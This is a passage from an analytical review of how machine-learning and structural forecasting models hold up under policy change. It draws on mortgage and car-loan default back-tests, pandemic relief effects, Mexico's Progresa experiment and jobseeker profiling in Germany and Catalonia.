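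Two easier ways of adding economic structure failed in Xu's simplest economy. The first replaced the model's equations with straight-line approximations around the economy's average. Under extreme shocks, its error was about 0.8, twice that of the simple neural network. The second penalised the neural network for predictions that broke the model's accounting and production equations. The network's predictions already satisfied those equations on the training data, so the penalty had little effect. Xu had left out the equations for how people weigh the present against the future because those equations may not stay valid when policy changes, but they were the ones that mattered for unfamiliar conditions.

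### Whether the simulated economy resembles the real one

Xu changed only the size of the shocks or the policy rule, so the cause of each increase in error is clear. The tests cannot show whether real economies behave like the simulated ones. In the benefit economy, benefits affect employment only by raising wages and discouraging hiring. The simulation omits the way recipients' spending helps keep shops in business, and none of the eight economies includes loan defaults. A forecaster trained on data from the benefit economy would therefore treat the benefit supplements of 2020 purely as a cause of unemployment. Xu accepts that simulated data can be "confidently wrong" in exactly the conditions where no real data exist to correct them.

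One way to test a forecasting model is to train it on simulated data and have it forecast real outcomes, as Chib, Tan and Zhang (2025) did in *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*. They fitted a DSGE model to US data from 1947 to 1959 and used it to simulate 10 million quarters. They then trained small transformers on batches that were 90% simulated data and 10% real data from 1960 to 2017. For each quarter from late 2017 to mid-2025, the transformers predicted which of ten ranges each of seven economic variables would fall into.

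The transformer's forecasts put the interest rate in the right range 71% of the time, against 48% for a standard linear model, and gave the actual outcomes more probability than the linear model did for five of the seven variables. But they got output growth right in only 4 of the 31 quarters, when guessing would get about 3 right on average. The linear model did better on hours worked, the only one of the seven variables that measures employment. The transformer's forecasts of hours improved when Chib and colleagues raised the share of real data to 90%, which they think may be because the simulator describes hours badly.

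Simulated data can also come from purely statistical formulas rather than an economic model. *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for economic data, was pretrained on such series with abrupt changes. This training cannot teach a forecaster how a payment pause affects defaults, but it might teach it to adapt quickly once the data start to change.

### Detecting a break from recent observations

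*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly transformers can adapt in this way. In-context learning means that a network adjusts its predictions to the examples in its input while its fitted weights stay the same. In the main experiment, each sequence had 30 pairs of inputs and outcomes. One linear rule generated the first pairs and an unrelated rule generated the rest. The rule changed between the 10th and 20th pair in training, and after the 12th in the tests.

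The best a forecaster can do without knowing the date of the switch is to weigh up the possible dates:

forecast = sum over dates k of (probability that the break came at k) × (forecast from the data since k)

For instance, a lender might think it 70% likely that relief changed its borrowers' behaviour three months ago. If the data since then imply a 2% default rate, and the lender would otherwise forecast 6%, the combined forecast is 3.2%. Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can approximate this calculation as closely as desired, and the transformers they trained came close to it.

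Even so, these transformers made errors at the switch that were almost ten times as large as those at the start of a sequence, when they had no examples to go on. They needed several new observations to recover, which could take a lender with quarterly default figures a year or more to collect.

When the researchers supplied the date of the switch in advance, the spike disappeared, but the error still rose to its starting level because the date gave no information about the new rule. When they supplied it just after the switch, the transformer made one very bad forecast and then did as well as if it had known the date in advance. In another version, where the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one, transformers trained on many such reversals used the old data to predict the new outcomes well. A lender that knows when relief will end also needs evidence about what comes next, perhaps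 from before the programme.

The researchers also ran tests on real data with an existing pretrained model. One used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, cut into windows around known policy changes. Giving the model each observation's distance in time from the policy change reduced its error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, and the advantage faded as new data came in. All versions of the model, including the one without the date, were given whether the policy was expected to push cases up or down. They could also draw on every other episode in the collection, including later ones that would not have been available to a real forecaster.

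In the other test, the model predicted the US federal funds rate and the S&P 500 share index one day ahead. Adding the number of business days to or from the nearest Federal Reserve policy announcement as an input reduced the average error for both. The model had many earlier announcements to learn from because the Federal Reserve makes several a year, whereas relief programmes end much less often.

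### Mexico's school grants

Field experiments avoid the problem of an unrealistic simulator. In 1997, Mexico began Progresa, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The payments averaged about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, officials randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the grants and 186 to go without.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, built a structural model in which parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether their existing children go to school, work or stay at home. They fitted it only to families who had received no grant. School subsidies did not vary in these data, but children's wages did, and a family gives up those wages when a child goes to school. The model treats a grant for attending school as an offset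 to the lost wages. Its predictions came close to the results of the experiment.

In *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (2018), Chen compared five machine-learning models with a structural model. He trained the five on 12,595 records of children whose families had received no grant, then used them to predict attendance in the grant villages in 1998, the first year of payments. Across eight groups of children, the machine-learning models' average errors were 2.15 to 2.54 percentage points, compared with 2.76 for the structural model. He took the structural model's results from Wolpin and Todd's *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). Chen concluded that the Lucas critique might matter little in practice for this kind of programme.

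His figures support a weaker conclusion. The structural model did worse overall because of its errors in two small groups: 7.2 points for 66 girls and 8.4 points for 96 boys. Chance alone would typically move attendance by 5 or 6 points in groups that small. Over the other six groups, its average error was 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 to 3.0 for the learned forecasters.

The comparison also scored forecasts of the level of attendance, although the policy question was how much the grant changed it. Two of the learned forecasters, both decision trees, did not use household income and so did not account for the grant, yet they still beat the structural model. One of them had overstated attendance among girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages without grants by 6.4 points in 1998. Attendance in the grant villages was about 9 points higher, so the same overstatement brought its forecast closer to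 the truth there. Some inputs may also have revealed part of the outcome being forecast. One was the share of a family's older girls who had ever attended secondary school, which could rise as soon as the grant brought a girl into school.

Conditions in Mexico were unusually favourable for learned forecasters. Random assignment made the families in the training data closely resemble those in the test. The forecasters had to predict only a year ahead, and incomes already varied widely among families without grants. According to programme staff, officials had also taken care not to tell those families about the programme, so they had little reason to change their behaviour in advance. A national relief programme in a recession usually has none of these advantages, except perhaps the short horizon.

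The learned forecasters did much worse when Chen simulated families' whole histories from the year of marriage. Their errors exceeded 30 points for some groups, while the structural model's stayed within about 10. The structural model could also simulate untried policies, such as a single bonus for finishing junior secondary school. A learned forecaster that represents a grant only as extra income cannot distinguish a payment for attending school from an unconditional one.

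Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, later used the Mexican results to recommend which Moroccan children should receive a similar grant, then checked the recommendations against a Moroccan experiment. A structural model and a simple extrapolation by age and sex did best. A version of the random forest did worse, apparently because it had picked up differences between children that were specific to Mexico. These results were preliminary and came from a single pair of countries.

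Something similar happened in a study of choices under risk by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. They predicted how much certain money people would accept in place of a lottery. Random forests slightly outperformed economic models when the training and test data came from the same group of people. When the researchers moved the models to new groups, the random forest's error ranged up to 6.4 times the best achievable error, against 2.6 times for the leading economic model. (Both figures are 95th percentiles.)

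The random forests had trouble with unfamiliar lotteries. Economic theory's advantage over the forests almost vanished when every group had faced the same lotteries and only people's responses differed. Relief can cause both kinds of change for a lender, since it can alter the mix of applicants and how often they repay.

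## Back-tests of mortgage and car loan default models

In a back-test, a model fitted to earlier data predicts a later period whose outcome is already known. Lenders have records of millions of loans, so researchers can measure how large the model's errors become when real conditions change. The causes of these errors are harder to identify than in a simulated economy, because house prices, lending standards, unemployment and relief often change together.

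### Mortgages from 2004 to 2016

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?*, ran an early test of machine learning on US mortgages. Two earlier studies had found that models fitted to older subprime loans predicted too few defaults on newer ones. In one, a model fitted to loans from 2003 predicted about 40% too few defaults on loans from 2006. The other attributed the shortfall to the growth of securitisation, which gives lenders less reason to look closely at borrowers because they sell the loans to investors. Kiefer and Mayock wanted to know whether models would also fail on ordinary mortgages, including those made after the subprime securities market collapsed, and whether a more flexible model would do better.

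Kiefer and Mayock used records of nearly 24 million mortgages taken out between 2004 and 2016. A loan counted as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender began foreclosure or wrote the loan off. They fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to each year's loans, then used each model to predict the number of defaults among the loans from every year. The inputs included the borrower's credit score, debt payments relative to income, and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the home's value).

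The random forest and a second version of the logistic regression also used actual local unemployment, local house prices and mortgage rates over the following 24 months. No lender could have known these in advance, so their results show how well the models would do with a perfect economic forecast.

Among loans for buying a home, 11.8% of those from 2007 defaulted, compared with 1.4% of those from 2015. Without the economic data, a logistic regression fitted to the 2007 loans predicted 363% too many defaults among the 2015 loans, and one fitted to the 2015 loans predicted 85% too few among the 2007 loans. Errors could be large even between adjacent years. The model fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37% too few defaults for 2007, and the model fitted to 2007 loans predicted 47% too many for 2006. The models were more accurate in calmer years. One fitted to 2012 loans was within about 20% for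 each of the next four years.

A perfect economic forecast reduced the errors but left many of them large. With one, the 2006 model predicted 12% too few defaults for 2007, down from 37%. But a model fitted to 2005 loans still predicted 109% too many defaults for 2015, and one fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42% too many. The 2009 and 2015 loans both date from after the crash, so the boom in subprime securities cannot fully explain the errors.

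The random forest usually did worse than the logistic regression with the same inputs. After training on the 2007 loans, the random forest predicted 543 defaults among the 2015 loans, but there were actually 9,619.

These errors came mainly from changes in the economy and in lending standards, not from relief. Relief prevents defaults, so a model fitted before a relief programme should predict too many. The models fitted to loans from before the crash predicted too few for 2007, because house prices then fell and unemployment rose. The largest overpredictions came from applying models of crash-era loans to later years, when house prices were rising and lenders had become stricter. After the crash, the US government extended unemployment benefits and subsidised changes to mortgage terms. This may have prevented some defaults, but it cannot explain why so many more borrowers defaulted than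 the models predicted.

### What household data show about the mortgage errors

A borrower who can no longer afford a mortgage can usually sell the home and repay the loan, unless the debt exceeds the home's value (negative equity). In one leading theory, negative equity is enough to cause default. In another, the borrower must also suffer a financial shock, such as losing a job. Lenders cannot know when they approve a loan whether the borrower will later have negative equity, so their models use the loan-to-value ratio to approximate that risk.

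Kiefer and Mayock used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968, to check how reliable this stand-in was. Among families with mortgages in the 1999 to 2003 surveys, a loan-to-value ratio ten percentage points higher meant about a 1-point higher chance of negative equity two years later. The difference was 3.8 points in 2007 and 5.3 in 2009, before falling to 1.5 in 2015. The ratio of mortgage payments to income was much more stable. A family with an average ratio could expect nearly the same ratio two years later, whichever survey it came from.

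Suppose that each year a fifth of borrowers with negative equity default and nobody else does. A loan-to-value ratio ten points higher would then add 0.2 percentage points to the default rate among families surveyed in 2003 and 1.1 points among those surveyed in 2009. A fitted model's coefficient on loan-to-value ratio would rise fivefold, even though borrowers responded to negative equity as before. Unemployment failed as a proxy for lost income in 2020 for a similar reason.

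In the fitted mortgage models, borrowing more than 99% of a home's value instead of less than 60% raised the chance of default by 17.6 percentage points among home-purchase loans from 2007. Among loans from 2016, the increase was only 0.9 points, smaller by a factor of about 20. Some of this fall was unavoidable, because differences in default rates shrink when defaults become rare, but the overall default rate fell by a factor of only 6.5. The effect of having a top credit score instead of a very low one fell by a factor of 7.5, roughly in line with the overall rate. So the loan-to-value ratio became a much weaker predictor, even allowing for the general fall in defaults, while the credit score's predictive power changed much less.

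Kiefer and Mayock also cite the Lucas critique. How much people borrow depends partly on how they expect house prices to change, so the relationship between the loan-to-value ratio and default may change when those expectations do. This is plausible, but the survey results can be explained without it, because falling house prices make a small down payment riskier whatever the buyer expected.

### Training on a mix of years

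If a model fails because its training data come from one kind of year, training it on many kinds should help. Kiefer and Mayock tested this by leaving out each year in turn, fitting the models to loans from the other 12, and predicting defaults in the omitted year. The table gives the errors for some of the home-purchase loans, with the economic data included. A minus sign means the model predicted too few defaults. The single-year columns give the lowest and highest errors among all 13 models, including the one fitted to the same year's loans.

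| Year of loans | Actual default rate | Logistic regression, single-year training | Logistic regression, mixed training | Random forest, single-year training | Random forest, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.1% | −74% to +17% | −7% | −52% to +152% | +119% |
| 2007 | 11.8% | −90% to 0% | −4% | −96% to +55% | +216% |
| 2010 | 3.3% | −27% to +157% | +18% | −81% to +36% | +135% |
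| 2012 | 2.1% | −39% to +98% | −1% | −96% to +455% | +4% |
| 2015 | 1.4% | −3% to +136% | +32% | −98% to +156% | −27% |

After mixed training, the logistic regression's average absolute error across all 13 years was 14% with the economic data and 61% without it. Mixed training data alone led the model towards an average of good and bad years, as in the earlier default example, because the model also needed information about which kind of year it was predicting.

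The benefit did not extend to all refinanced mortgages. With mixed training and the economic data, the logistic regression predicted about four times the actual number of defaults among refinanced loans from 2014, and more than six times the number for 2015. These errors were larger than those of any logistic regression fitted to a single year. Mixed training also used loans from later years, whereas a real lender preparing for 2007 would have had no records from 2008 to 2016.

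Mixed training barely helped the random forest. It avoided the most severe underpredictions, but the average size of its error for home-purchase loans was 102%. Kiefer and Mayock suggest that the forest's flexibility helped little because the data contained few inputs and default risk rises or falls steadily with the main ones.

The way they counted the forest's predicted defaults may also have made it unstable. With logistic regression, they added up probabilities, so 100 loans with a 5% risk each counted as five defaults. With the forest, they counted a loan as a default if at least 70% of the trees classified it as one, a cut-off they had chosen using loans from 2004. If slightly less than 70% of the trees classified each of 100 similar loans as a default, the predicted total was zero, but a small change in the economy could raise it to 100.

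Each tree was also trained on equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults, which removed information about how common defaults were. Kiefer and Mayock report that training on the original proportions generally made the forest less accurate, but they did not report a version that summed well-calibrated probabilities. Their results are therefore strong evidence against this way of using a random forest, but weaker evidence against flexible models in general.

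### How a car loan model forecasts two years ahead

Large-scale relief began in 2020, so testing its effect requires more recent loans. *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models* (Fritsch and Prescott, 2026) follows 296,388 US car loans between 2000 and 2025, using records from every June and December.

Each loan is in one of four states. A loan is current if its payments are less than 30 days late, and delinquent if they are 30 to 89 days late. It is in default once it is at least 90 days late, or after a repossession, bankruptcy or write-off. The fourth state is exit without default, usually because the borrower has paid off or refinanced the loan. A current or delinquent loan can move to any state, but default and exit are final.

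The model estimates the probability of each move over the next six months. Its inputs include the borrower's original credit score, the type of lender, the age of the loan, and the past year's change in unemployment and house prices in the borrower's state. It applies these probabilities four times to forecast two years ahead.

For example, suppose that over six months 84% of current loans stay current, 3% become delinquent, 1% default and 12% exit. Of the delinquent loans, 40% become current again, 20% stay delinquent, 25% default and 15% exit. These figures are invented, and for simplicity they stay fixed, whereas the real model updates them as loans age and the economy changes. Starting with 1,000 current loans, the forecast is:

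| Time | Current | Delinquent | Defaulted so far | Exited so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 840 | 30 | 10 | 120 |
| 12 months | 718 | 31 | 26 | 225 |
| 18 months | 615 | 28 | 41 | 316 |
| 24 months | 528 | 24 | 54 | 394 |

The two-year default rate is 5.4%. In the second six months, for example, 1% of the 840 current loans and 25% of the 30 delinquent loans default, which adds about 16 defaults to the 10 from the first six months.

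Many lenders and regulators use a simpler model that predicts only whether a loan will default. It counts paid-off loans as if they could still default, and it does not track delinquent borrowers who catch up. Fritsch and Prescott compared this model with the four-state model on two-year forecasts covering 2007 to 2025. The simpler model's average error was 18% of the actual default rate, compared with about 10% for the four-state model.

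### A weaker link between unemployment and default

Fritsch and Prescott first fitted the model to data up to 2006, then refitted it every six months as new data arrived. They focused on how unemployment affected the relative risk of default, which is the probability that a current loan defaults divided by the probability that it stays current. In the model, each one-point rise in unemployment multiplies this relative risk by the same factor:

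new relative risk = old relative risk × (1 + g)^(rise in unemployment)

With data up to 2006, g, the increase in relative risk for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, was about 16%. It was slightly under 10% after the 2007 to 2009 recession and about 3% after 2020. These differences compound in a severe recession. A ten-point rise in unemployment multiplies the relative risk by about 4.4 (1.16^10) when g is 16%, but by only 1.3 when g is 3%.

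| Data used | Effect of one point of unemployment | Effect of ten points | Six-month default rate after a ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006 | 16% | × 4.4 | 4.3% |
| Up to 2019 | 9% | × 2.4 | 2.3% |
| After 2020 | 3% | × 1.3 | 1.3% |

The last column applies each effect to the invented current loans above, which have a 1% default rate before unemployment rises. A bank using the 2006 estimate in a stress test would predict more than three times as many defaults over those six months as one using the latest estimate.

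The 16% figure is uncertain. It comes from a period with only one recession, a mild one in 2001, so using it for a ten-point rise means extrapolating a long way. Fritsch and Prescott's 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from about 10.5% to 21%, which compounds to a multiple of between 2.7 and 6.9 over ten points. This range is probably too narrow, because their method accounts for repeated observations of the same loan but not for many borrowers in one state experiencing the same economic shock.

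### The 2020 forecast error

Fritsch and Prescott measured the change's effect on a real forecast by using the model as it stood in December 2019 to predict defaults over 2020 and 2021, given the actual path of unemployment and house prices. It overpredicted the two-year default rate by about one percentage point, or 25% of the actual rate, which implies a forecast of about 5% and an outcome of about 4%. The simpler default-only model overpredicted by 34%.

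They then repeated the forecast with coefficients fitted to data up to June 2020, which removed about two-thirds of the error. When they restored only the old unemployment coefficient, the forecast was about halfway between the other two. So about a third of the one-point error came from the changed effect of unemployment, about a third came from changes in the other coefficients, and about a third remained after refitting.

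The coefficients on variables other than unemployment may also have absorbed some effects of relief. In June 2020, the sharpest change was in the coefficient for a seasonal adjustment that separates winter and spring from the rest of the year. Car buyers' seasonal habits are unlikely to have changed so much in six months. Fritsch and Prescott presume that this coefficient was picking up part of the pandemic's effect.

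The forecast error was largest in percentage points for borrowers with the lowest credit scores, but largest relative to the actual default rate for those with the highest scores, who rarely default. Small errors on loans to borrowers with good credit can still add up for lenders, because these borrowers take out most car loans.

A change in the mix of borrowers could also have caused the error. To check this, Fritsch and Prescott compared the model's average predictions for December 2019 and December 2021. They attributed 60% to 70% of the difference to economic conditions, 20% to 30% to the new coefficients, and about 18% to changes in borrowers and their loans. This calculation explains why the predictions changed rather than why they were wrong, but it suggests that the mix of borrowers, as far as recorded characteristics can show, was not the main problem.

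### Testing whether relief caused the change

Fritsch and Prescott accept that relief prevented many defaults in 2020 but argue that it does not fully explain the lasting change in the model. They give three main pieces of evidence.

The first check was to refit the model without any loan that had ever been in forbearance. The new forecasts almost exactly matched those for the full sample, including the large errors in 2020. If forbearance had been hiding defaults that would otherwise have followed the old pattern, removing those loans should have visibly changed the forecasts.

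This is good evidence that forbearance on the car loans themselves was not the main cause, but it does not rule out other kinds of relief. Borrowers who never paused their car payments still received stimulus cheques and larger unemployment benefits, and many had stopped paying their student loans or mortgages, which left them more money for car payments. Excluding the forbearance loans also removes many of the borrowers closest to default, so the remaining loans would have had fewer defaults in any case.

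The second test added a pandemic dummy, a variable that lets the model raise or lower overall default risk in 2020 and 2021. The unemployment coefficient still fell, but more slowly, and it settled slightly higher. Fritsch and Prescott conclude that the effects of the pandemic measures persisted beyond those two years.

A dummy is a poor test of relief, however, because relief changes how strongly defaults respond to unemployment. In the earlier example, relief changes the default rate from 1 + 0.5u to 1 + 0.1u. Suppose one state has 8% unemployment and another has 16%. Without relief, their default rates would be 5% and 9%. With relief, they are 1.8% and 2.6%, a drop of 3.2 points in the first state and 6.4 points in the second. No single adjustment fits both, so a model with a dummy still has to reduce its unemployment coefficient. The dummy in the car loan model is multiplicative but has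 the same limitation. A better test would let the effect of unemployment differ in 2020 and 2021.

The third piece of evidence is that the coefficient had already fallen from 16% to slightly under 10% after the 2007 to 2009 recession, long before the pandemic programmes. Relief might explain part of this fall too, since Congress sent out tax rebates and extended unemployment benefits in that recession, but those programmes were much smaller relative to the income people lost.

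Alternatively, the model may have the wrong functional form. In it, every extra point of unemployment multiplies the relative risk by the same factor, whether unemployment rises by one point or ten. If the true effect levels off in deep recessions, the estimated coefficient would fall after each one, even if neither relief nor borrowers' behaviour had changed.

Fritsch and Prescott also tried adding the level of unemployment, interest rates and used-car prices, but the forecasts hardly changed. None of these variables measures household income after relief payments, which deRitis thought the loss models lacked. Their tests therefore leave open the most direct explanation involving relief.

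### Why the low estimate may persist

The coefficient stayed at about 3% until the data ended in 2025, years after the relief programmes had ended. Each new estimate used all the data since 2000, including the unusual months of 2020, so the coefficient could have persisted without a structural break.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the true effect of one point of unemployment is always 16%, except in two half-years of heavy relief when it is zero. In 40 ordinary half-years, unemployment is one point higher or lower than a year earlier. In the two relief half-years, it is first eight points higher and then eight points lower. A standard linear regression weights each half-year by the square of the change in unemployment, so the ordinary half-years have a total weight of 40 and the two relief half-years have a weight of 128. The estimated effect is:

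(40 × 16% + 128 × 0%) / 168 = 3.8%

After eight more ordinary half-years, in which the true effect is again 16%, the estimate has risen only to 4.4%. A single year of relief could therefore keep the estimate low for a very long time, even if the old relationship had fully returned.

Fritsch and Prescott's model is more complicated than this calculation. The calculation shows that a low coefficient in 2025 is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it does not show that the old relationship has returned. Their remark that unemployment is becoming "nearly meaningless" for predicting car loan defaults is therefore too strong. They could test for a lasting change by fitting the model only to data from after 2021, but unemployment changed so little between then and 2025 that the estimate would be very imprecise.

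A lender cannot solve the problem just by removing unemployment from the model. When Fritsch and Prescott removed both unemployment and house prices, the model predicted defaults better in the two big recessions but exits worse. The reduced model would also give the same default forecast for a mild recession and a severe one, so it would be useless for a stress test.

### Stable predictors and payment holidays in the UK

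The total number of defaults can change a lot while the differences between borrowers stay much the same. In *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, Rau and Shuaib (2022) studied 591,400 loans of up to £25,000, made from 2017 to 2021 through a UK peer-to-peer platform, which matches borrowers with lenders. They counted a borrower as defaulting if the borrower fell more than three months behind within nine months of taking out the loan.

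The researchers fitted several kinds of model to six months of loans and tested them on the next three months, then moved both periods forward three months and repeated the process. The most useful predictors hardly changed during the pandemic. A borrower's total debt ranked first in three-quarters of the test periods and second or third in the others, while information about their postcode consistently ranked near the bottom. Defaults on short loans were harder to predict than those on long ones, especially during the pandemic. Short loans have higher monthly payments relative to income, so a sudden loss of income may cause more trouble for those borrowers.

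Random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, generally performed best. This is compatible with Kiefer and Mayock's result because the two studies tested models differently. Rau and Shuaib measured how well their models separated loans that defaulted from those that didn't, and refitted the models every three months. Kiefer and Mayock assessed the predicted number of defaults and sometimes applied a model to loans made a decade later.

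The UK test also gave the models information that a real lender would not have had. By this definition, it takes nine months to learn whether a loan has defaulted. To predict defaults on loans from early 2020, the models trained on loans from the second half of 2019, and some of those loans' outcomes were not known until September 2020. The training data therefore included some effects of the pandemic and of payment holidays, a British form of forbearance.

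Those holidays visibly lowered recorded defaults. The nine-month default rate began to fall sharply with loans made in July 2019, eight months before the programme started. These loans were among the first to reach March 2020 before their nine months were over, so a payment holiday could postpone a default beyond the period the researchers measured.

Rau and Shuaib also report a "structural break" linked to payment holidays, by which they mean a jump between groups of borrowers, not a change over time. The share of borrowers who took a holiday rose steadily as predicted default risk rose from 10% to 40%, then jumped well above this trend at around 50%. They argue that borrowers with a 50% risk were the least certain whether they would be able to repay, so they took holidays as a precaution.

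There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. Rau and Shuaib added artificial defaults to their training data to help the models learn from rare events, which usually makes predicted probabilities too high, so some borrowers with a predicted risk of 50% may have had a much lower risk. Borrowers also do not know their scores. Still, the jump shows that the use of relief can vary irregularly with risk, so a lender cannot assume that a payment holiday programme will reduce recorded defaults by the same proportion in every group.

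Models can also become worse at separating riskier borrowers from safer ones. In *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, Breeden (2025), who works for a credit modelling firm, tested US mortgage scores across two-year periods and found that 2020 to 2021 was the outlier unless he adjusted the data for pandemic conditions.

### What back-tests cannot separate

A back-test can measure an error precisely and still leave several explanations for it. In the default equation used earlier, d = 1 + k(1 − r)u, data on defaults and unemployment can identify only the product k(1 − r). Suppose this product falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during a recession. Relief could have caused the fall by raising r, the share of lost income replaced, from 0.5 to 0.9. Or r could have stayed at 0.5 while borrowers' fragility, k, fell from 1 to 0.2, perhaps because lenders had turned away people with few savings. Both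 explanations fit the data equally well, but if any extra relief then ends and unemployment is 10%, the first implies a default rate of 6% and the second 2%.

Even more factors could explain a weak measured link between unemployment and default in the real events of 2020. Many people who lost their jobs expected to return within weeks, so each percentage point of unemployment may have meant less lost income than in earlier recessions, even before any relief. Lockdowns left people with fewer ways to spend money, which made it easier to keep up with loan payments. Lenders tightened their standards, and forbearance kept some missed payments out of the records. Most of these changes happened within the same few months.

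To isolate the effect of relief, researchers need borrowers who faced similar job losses at the same time but received different amounts of help, for example because they lived in states with different benefit rules. Adding more loans from the same period would not isolate it. Fritsch and Prescott had almost 1.7 million observations, but these covered only three recessions and one pandemic.

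## Back-tests of unemployment forecasts and jobseeker profiling

Pandemic relief changed unemployment records as well as credit files. Furlough schemes kept some workers off the unemployment register, while wider benefit rules let other people claim for the first time. Researchers have since tested how well machine-learning models would have predicted individual jobseekers' outcomes and national unemployment totals under these conditions.

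### How profiling works

Profiling tools estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, typically from age, education, past wages and time spent in and out of work. Junquera and Kern (2025), in *From rules to forests*, distinguish three ways to make this estimate: a caseworker's judgement of each case, fixed rules written by an office, or a statistical model fitted to past records.

The office has to set a risk cut-off in advance, because people register every day and it cannot wait to rank a whole year's intake. This applies whether it helps everyone above a chosen risk or only as many people as it has places for.

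### German jobseekers before and during the pandemic

German caseworkers used their own judgement, not a statistical profiling model, to sort newly unemployed people into two groups according to whether they seemed likely to find work within six months. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, tested how well a model would have done the sorting. They used a 2% sample of German administrative records from January 2011 to March 2021, with about 909,000 entries into unemployment.

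To imitate real use, a logistic regression and a random forest were trained on one year's entrants and tested on people who registered two years later. Work histories were the most useful inputs. In a test on 2018 entrants, the random forest's AUC was 0.63 with only personal characteristics such as age and schooling, 0.67 with the past year's work and wages added, and 0.69 with seven years of work history. Adding local wages and unemployment rates did not improve it.

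From 2013 to 2018 the forest's AUC stayed between 0.69 and 0.70. It fell to 0.67 in 2019 and 0.65 in 2020.

| | Registered in 2018 | Registered January to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed for over six months | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| AUC, random forest | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| AUC, logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Highest accuracy, random forest | 72.3% | 62.8% |
| Cut-off that gives this accuracy | 0.69 | 0.55 |
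| Accuracy of classing nobody as high risk | 71.3% | 59.5% |

Accuracy, the share of people whom the model classes correctly, fell by almost ten points. Most of that fall is weak evidence about the model. In 2018, when only 29% of people stayed unemployed, classing nobody as high risk would have been right 71% of the time. The forest beat this rule by just one point in 2018 and by about three in 2020.

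### Why AUC understates the damage

The change in the best cut-off suggests a larger problem than the drop in AUC from 0.69 to 0.65, because AUC measures only ranking. In 2020, lowering the cut-off from 0.69 to 0.55 raised accuracy, so at least half of the people with scores in between must have stayed unemployed for over six months, compared with at most half in 2018. A service that had kept its 2018 cut-off would have put everyone in this range in the low-risk group in 2020.

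Kunaschk and Lang's scores are not probabilities, because they gave the two outcomes equal weight in training. But a simple calculation shows what would happen to a model that had been well calibrated in 2018. Suppose that people who stay unemployed, and people who find work, each look just as they did before, and only the sizes of the two groups change. AUC then stays exactly the same. The correct odds (the chance of staying unemployed divided by the chance of not doing so) rise for everyone:

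new odds = old odds × (40.5 / 59.5) / (28.7 / 71.3) = old odds × 1.69

A jobseeker with a predicted risk of 20% now has a true risk of 30%, and one with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of 53%. If the service gave priority to everyone with at least a 40% risk, it would overlook people with scores between about 28% and 40%. It could correct the scores with this formula, but only once it knew the new share, which for people who registered in March 2020 was not until September.

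### Short-time work and the people who registered

AUC fell in Germany, so something other than the size of the two groups must also have changed. One possible cause is the change in the mix of jobseekers. Those who registered in 2020 had earned about 12,500 euros in the previous year, compared with 10,300 for those who registered in 2018, and had worked 20 more days.

Between early 2018 and early 2020 the forest's AUC fell by 5.4 points (0.054) among people who had not worked at all in the previous year and by a similar 6.2 points among those who had worked almost all of it. If the unfamiliar mix had caused the problem, the models' loss of accuracy should have been concentrated among people with good work histories, who had rarely faced long unemployment before. The fall varied more by industry, from under 2 points for health workers to over 10 for construction and manufacturing workers,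 but it did not track the rise in long-term unemployment.

The timing also suggests that a change in the mix of jobseekers was not the main cause. The share who became long-term unemployed began to rise among people who registered in September 2019, because their first six months ran into the first lockdown. They had registered well before the pandemic could affect who joined the register.

Short-time work, which German firms used on an unprecedented scale, could still have raised the measured long-term share without harming anyone's prospects. Suppose that 1,411 people would normally register and 405 of them, or 28.7%, would stay unemployed for over six months. If the scheme keeps on the payroll 411 people who would otherwise have registered and quickly found work, only 1,000 register, and the same 405 make up 40.5%.

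That cannot be the whole explanation, because the number of long spells also rose. In the sample, 26,565 people who registered in the first nine months of 2020 stayed unemployed for over six months, compared with 24,804 for all of 2018. Kunaschk and Lang cannot show how much short-time work contributed, because they do not separate its effect from that of the lockdowns, which closed workplaces and stopped many firms from hiring. As with loan defaults, measuring the effect of relief would require comparing similar cases that received different amounts of it.

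### Catalonia's rules and four models

The employment service in Catalonia profiles jobseekers with hand-written rules. Its employability score adds up 16 items and runs from 0 to 139 points. A driving licence and more than five years of regular work each earn 10 points. The score does not include past unemployment. A separate set of rules sorts people into groups for their first appointment or course, and caseworkers changed the result in a fifth of cases.

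Junquera and Kern compared the score with a logistic regression, a logistic regression that penalises large coefficients, a random forest, and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the last. They trained the models on unemployment spells that began between 2017 and 2020, then predicted which spells from 2022 would last at least a year.

The researchers ran the test on all spells from 2022, then on a restricted set of 11,082 spells that the service had scored. The restricted set leaves out people who joined an employment programme, because the programme might have changed the outcome, and people who speak neither Catalan nor Spanish. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual risk. The average forecasts and the 36% outcome below are calculated from the ratios and error rates the researchers report.

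| | AUC, all spells | Average forecast, all spells | AUC, restricted set | Average forecast, restricted set | Calibration error, restricted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | | | 0.593 | 58% | 22.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 0.742 | 33% | 0.646 | 38% | 12.3 points |
| Random forest | 0.758 | 31% | 0.735 | 39% | 3.7 points |
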